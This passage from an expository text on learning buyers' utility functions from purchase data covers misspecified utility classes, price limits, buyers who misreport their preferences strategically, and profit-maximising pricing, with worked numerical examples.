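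Suppose our buyer cannot tell apart options within 6% of each other and always takes lentils in such cases. The buyer then takes lentils at 1.75, and the search ends at $7/4$ instead of $5/3$. This ratio is wrong about the buyer's tastes, but it predicts purchases better than the true ratio does, because the buyer buys lentils up to a price of about 1.77. If the buyer instead misreads one particular price tag, the learner can expose the mistake by trying a slightly different price.

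Buyers may also choose badly because finding out about the goods takes too much effort. *Eliciting Informed Preferences* (2025) proposes adding bets to standard methods of asking people for their preferences, so that their choices still reflect their preferences when information is hard to process.

### A buyer outside the class

A learner that assumes the wrong class can get a definite answer without any sign of trouble. Suppose a buyer likes lentils and beans equally. The first kilogram of the two together is worth 2 kilograms of rice, and any more is worth only half a kilogram of rice per kilogram. With rice, lentils and beans as goods 1, 2 and 3, the utility function is

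$$U(x) = x_1 + \min\{\,2(x_2+x_3),\; 1.5 + 0.5(x_2+x_3)\,\}.$$

The algorithm for linear buyers first offers each good at a price of 1 with a budget of 3, and the buyer takes all three. It then compares lentils with rice while beans are too expensive to buy, and beans with rice while lentils are too expensive. In each comparison the buyer can get at most one kilogram of lentils or beans, so the buyer behaves exactly like a linear buyer with a ratio of 2. The learner outputs weights of $1/5$, $2/5$ and $2/5$. These weights fit every answer and would still fit if the learner repeated every query.

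One more query exposes the error. If every price is 1 and the budget is 2, the learned function predicts that the buyer will take a kilogram of lentils and a kilogram of beans. The real buyer takes a kilogram of rice and one kilogram of lentils and beans combined. The search missed this because in every query where the buyer could afford lentils and beans together, the buyer could also afford all the rice.

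Sometimes an answer contains evidence that an assumption is false, but the algorithm treats it as consistent with the assumption. The earlier buyer with two segments values the first 0.4 kilograms of lentils at $5/3$ and the rest at $2/3$. If the algorithm assumes linear utility, its third query sets both prices and the budget to 1, and the buyer takes 0.4 kilograms of lentils and 0.6 of rice. A linear buyer would mix the goods only if they were indifferent, so the algorithm stops and outputs a ratio of 1. At a lentil price of 1.2, a linear buyer with that ratio would buy only rice, but this buyer still takes 0.4 kilograms of lentils.

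No finite number of extra queries can rule out every buyer outside the class, since the buyer might behave differently at a price the learner has not tried. Random checks can still bound how often the learned function is wrong. If the function correctly predicts 59 out of 59 purchases at prices drawn at random from the same distribution as future prices, the learner can be 95% confident that the function is wrong less than 5% of the time.

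Nowak builds such checks into the search for questions with two possible answers. The learner uses a third of its queries for the search and another third for random queries, then fits the best function in the class to the random queries' answers. If the two functions disagree, it uses the last third for random queries where their predictions differ, and keeps the function that makes fewer mistakes. With $m$ queries in total, the expected error of the function it keeps is at most $\sqrt{3/m}$ above that of the better of the two. For 3,000 queries, this margin is about 3 percentage points.

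### Limits on prices

Balcan and colleagues' search for linear weights uses prices of $2^{10n}$ to keep the buyer from choosing the other goods. For ten-digit weights ($n = 10$), that is about $10^{30}$, far more than any shop could charge. Saharoy and Tulabandhula (2018), in *An Online Algorithm for Learning Buyer Behavior under Realistic Pricing Restrictions*, point out that the search fails if each price must stay within a realistic interval.

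Such limits can make exact learning impossible for any algorithm. Suppose a shop sells only rice and lentils, with rice priced between 0.90 and 1.10 and lentils between 1.40 and 1.60. Lentils then always cost between 1.27 and 1.78 times as much as rice. A buyer who values a kilogram of lentils at 2 kilograms of rice and one who values it at 3 always make the same purchases in this shop.

Saharoy and Tulabandhula therefore aim for an approximate answer. Their quasi-linear buyer maximises value minus price, plus a small term that ensures there is always a single best bundle. The value may be a non-linear function of the amounts, but the seller must know everything about that function except its coefficients.

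The algorithm keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball in $d$ dimensions, that contains all the coefficients still considered possible. In each round, the seller does the following:

1. Pick the bundle whose value is most uncertain, given the ellipsoid.
2. Adjust prices within the permitted intervals to bring the buyer's purchase closer to that bundle, and use the prices and purchases to estimate its value.
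3. Cut away the part of the ellipsoid that the estimate rules out, and enclose the rest in a smaller ellipsoid.

The algorithm stops when it has determined the value of every bundle to within $\varepsilon$. Saharoy and Tulabandhula give the number of interactions as roughly $d^2\log(d/\varepsilon)$.

The price limits restrict how small $\varepsilon$ can be. The guarantee holds only if $\varepsilon > 4d\tau$, where $\tau$ bounds the error that the limits cause in an estimated value. By the paper's formula, $\tau$ is at least the highest of the lower price limits times the largest total amount the buyer can take. In the shop above, with one kilogram of each good on sale, $\tau$ is at least $1.40 \times 2 = 2.8$, so $\varepsilon$ must be above 22. Since the whole stock never costs more than 2.70, the guarantee is useless here. It can be informative only if the lowest permitted prices are close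 to zero.

### Buyers who hide their preferences

A buyer who knows that the seller will use their answers to set prices has a reason to lie. Suppose a shopper values a weekly bag of coffee at 11. The seller knows only that the value is a whole number from 1 to 16, and plans to find it by binary search and then charge it. The first price is 8.5. An honest shopper buys for a surplus of 2.5, but the seller soon finds the true value and charges 11 from then on, which leaves no surplus. If the shopper refuses, the seller tries 4.5 the next week, and the shopper can buy for a surplus of 6.5. A shopper who refuses every price in the search pays 1 a week afterwards.

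Learning cannot help the seller if the buyer is strategic and as patient as the seller. In that case, no way of changing prices over time earns more than charging the best single-round price every time. Albert, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) call this the No Learning Theorem in *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* If all 16 values are equally likely, the best fixed price is 8 or 9, which earns an average of 4.5 a week. Knowing the value would bring in an average of 8.5.

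Most positive results therefore assume a less strategic buyer. Some papers assume the buyer values future surplus less than the seller does. Others, including *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2025), assume the buyer thinks only about the current round. Honest answers are more plausible if the person benefits from them. *Online Convex Optimization Perspective for Learning from Dynamically Revealed Preferences* (2020) gives the example of a streaming platform that learns what its users like.

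Albert and colleagues prove that pricing is an unusually hard case. They study games in which a leader, such as a guard, commits to a strategy and a follower with unknown preferences, such as a poacher, responds. When the payoffs are random, the chance that the leader can profit from learning approaches 1 as the number of possible follower types grows, even if the follower is fully strategic.

Auctioneers can remove the incentive to lie by using the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule, which charges each bidder for the loss their presence causes the others. Zhang and Conitzer note that under this rule no bidder can gain by lying in response to any query, as long as the others answer truthfully. The rule is of little use to a shop with one customer and plenty of stock, because the customer causes no loss to anyone and so pays nothing.

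Lying can also hurt the buyer. *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (Araldo, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who can take public transport or drive, and a government that offers a larger subsidy to people who are more reluctant to leave the car at home. In earlier models, the traveller could simply report a false preference. Here the government infers preferences from past trips, so a traveller who pretends to prefer driving has to keep driving on days when public transport would suit them better. Araldo and colleagues prove an upper limit on the gain from this pretence, and the limit is stricter when the types of traveller are harder to tell apart.

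Two other papers from 2026 also find that manipulation need not prevent useful learning. In *Learning From Social Interactions*, a seller infers tastes from how often buyers interact with each other. Learning raises expected revenue by 12.5% if the buyers are unaware of it, and manipulation by aware buyers reduces revenue by at most 3.9%. The seller's defence against manipulation leaves some demand unmet among buyers with a low willingness to pay. *Network Intervention by Polling Strategic Agents* relies on uncertainty instead of payments. People who do not know how their answer will affect the price, and who prepare for the worst case, have little reason to misreport by much.

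Some buyers may want to hide their tastes for reasons other than price. Amin and colleagues cite a 2014 result by Rachel Cummings, Federico Echenique and Adam Wierman about consumers who choose bundles strategically to keep a merchant from learning their preferences. The merchant cannot learn anything from the purchases unless it can assume that the utility function is separable.

### Why a merchant might need exact weights

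Amin and colleagues require exact weights, although their merchant only wants profit. In their model the buyer always spends the whole budget $B$. If good $j$ costs the merchant $c_j$ per unit, the profit is $B - c \cdot x$, so the merchant wants the buyer to spend the money on goods that are cheap to supply. It also wants prices as high as possible, because the buyer then gets fewer units for the same money.

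Because of these two aims, the best prices leave the buyer almost indifferent. Suppose a buyer has a budget of 0.6 and values a kilogram of rice as much as 0.75 kilograms of lentils. No price may exceed 1. Lentils cost the merchant 0.7 per kilogram and rice costs 0.1, so the merchant wants to sell rice. It sets the price of lentils to 1 and the price of rice just below 0.75, the highest price at which the buyer still prefers rice. The table shows what happens if the merchant's estimate of the 0.75 ratio is slightly wrong.

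| Estimated ratio | Price of rice | Purchase | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | 0.739 | 0.81 kg of rice | 0.52 |
| 0.75 | 0.749 | 0.80 kg of rice | 0.52 |
| 0.76 | 0.759 | 0.60 kg of lentils | 0.18 |

An overestimate of little more than 1% costs the merchant about two thirds of its profit.

With $d$ goods, the best prices have a similar form. Every good the buyer takes gives at least some cut-off amount of utility per unit of money, and every other good gives at most that amount. Raising the price of a purchased good until its utility per unit of money falls to the cut-off, or its price reaches the limit of 1, never hurts the merchant. Amin and colleagues prove that some optimal cut-off equals one of the weights $a_k$, so the price of good $j$ is $\min\{a_j/a_k, 1\}$ and the merchant has only $d$ price vectors to compare.

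At each of these price vectors, the buyer is indifferent between several goods. The merchant works out which of the buyer's equally good bundles is cheapest to supply. It then picks the most profitable of the $d$ cases and breaks the ties by slightly lowering the prices of the goods it wants to sell. If the merchant's error in a weight is larger than this reduction, it can reverse the buyer's choice. Amin and colleagues therefore assume that all weights are multiples of a fixed step, which lets the merchant learn them exactly.

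The table also suggests that exact weights are convenient for this algorithm but not necessary for near-optimal profit. Underestimating the ratio by 0.01 costs the merchant only about 0.001 of profit, so a merchant who knows the ratio is between 0.74 and 0.76 can set the price just below 0.74 and still earn almost the maximum. The same should work with more goods if the price reductions are larger than the possible errors and no price is close to zero.

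### Near-optimal profit without learning the utility function

In *Watch and Learn*, Roth, Ullman and Wu (2015) find nearly optimal prices without estimating any utility parameters. Their buyer also has quasi-linear utility and buys the bundle $x$ that maximises $v(x) - p \cdot x$. The seller observes the purchase and its own profit, but knows neither $v$ nor its cost function $c$ in advance.

The difficulty is that profit is not a concave function of prices, so standard methods for finding the maximum may fail. For example, let there be one good with $v(x) = \sqrt{x}$ and $c(x) = x$. At price $p$ the buyer takes $1/(4p^2)$ units, and the profit is

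$$\frac{1}{4p} - \frac{1}{4p^2}.$$

This function is concave only up to a price of 3. Beyond that it flattens out, so a seller that starts with a very high price sees almost no change in profit when it adjusts the price.

Roth and colleagues solve the problem by treating profit as a function of the amount sold. To sell $x$ units, the seller has to charge $1/(2\sqrt{x})$, so the profit is $\sqrt{x}/2 - x$, which is concave. Its maximum is at $x = 1/16$, where the price is 2 and the profit is $1/16$.

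The same change of variable works for many goods. The highest prices at which the buyer takes bundle $x$ are the marginal values $\nabla v(x)$, so the profit is $\nabla v(x)\cdot x - c(x)$. Suppose $v$ is homogeneous of degree $k$, meaning that multiplying every amount by $s$ multiplies the value by $s^k$. Euler's theorem then gives $\nabla v(x) \cdot x = k\,v(x)$, and the profit is

$$k\,v(x) - c(x).$$

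This is concave if $v$ is concave and $c$ is convex.

The seller cannot choose the bundle directly, but it can steer the buyer towards a target bundle $\hat x$ by repeatedly adjusting each price:

$$p_j \leftarrow p_j + \eta\,(x_j - \hat x_j),$$

where $x_j$ is the amount the buyer just took and $\eta$ is a step size. The price of a good rises if the buyer takes too much of it and falls if they take too little. In the example with one good, a target of $1/16$, a starting price of 1 and a step size of 4, the price goes to 1.75, 1.83 and 1.88, and eventually approaches 2. Saharoy and Tulabandhula adapted their own price adjustment from this procedure.

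Once the purchase is close enough to the target, the seller records the profit and chooses the next target using a general method for maximising a concave function from its values alone. This method needs about $d^{4.5}$ targets, up to logarithmic factors, and Roth and colleagues prove that the number of purchases per target is polynomial in $d$ and $1/\varepsilon$. For 20 goods, $d^{4.5}$ is about 716,000, so the problem is tractable in principle, but the method is far from practical for a shop.

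The method also requires a convex cost function that does not change too abruptly. The buyer's value function must be differentiable, homogeneous and strongly concave, meaning that its graph curves by at least a minimum amount everywhere. Cobb–Douglas functions whose exponents add up to less than 1 satisfy these conditions on bundles with a positive amount of every good. So do CES functions with positive $\rho$, provided that doubling a bundle less than doubles its value. The CES form used in the earlier sections does not satisfy them, because doubling a bundle exactly doubles its value.

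Linear utility functions fail too, because they have no curvature. A tiny price change can make a buyer with linear utility switch from one good to another, as in the example with rice and lentils, so the price adjustment may never settle on the target. With strong concavity, a small price change always leads to a small change in the purchase, so the seller can correct its errors gradually.

For the same reason, the method still works if the buyer only approximately maximises value minus price, or if the purchases include random noise that averages to zero. When the answers to the queries are exact, a variant of the method reduces the dependence on accuracy from polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ to polynomial in $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

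A seller that learns the utility function itself has an advantage when its circumstances change. If the cost of lentils doubles, the merchant in Amin and colleagues' model can calculate new prices from the weights it already knows, whereas the seller in Roth and colleagues' method has to search for the most profitable bundle again. Saharoy and Tulabandhula give this as a reason to learn the buyer's parameters first and decide how to use them afterwards.
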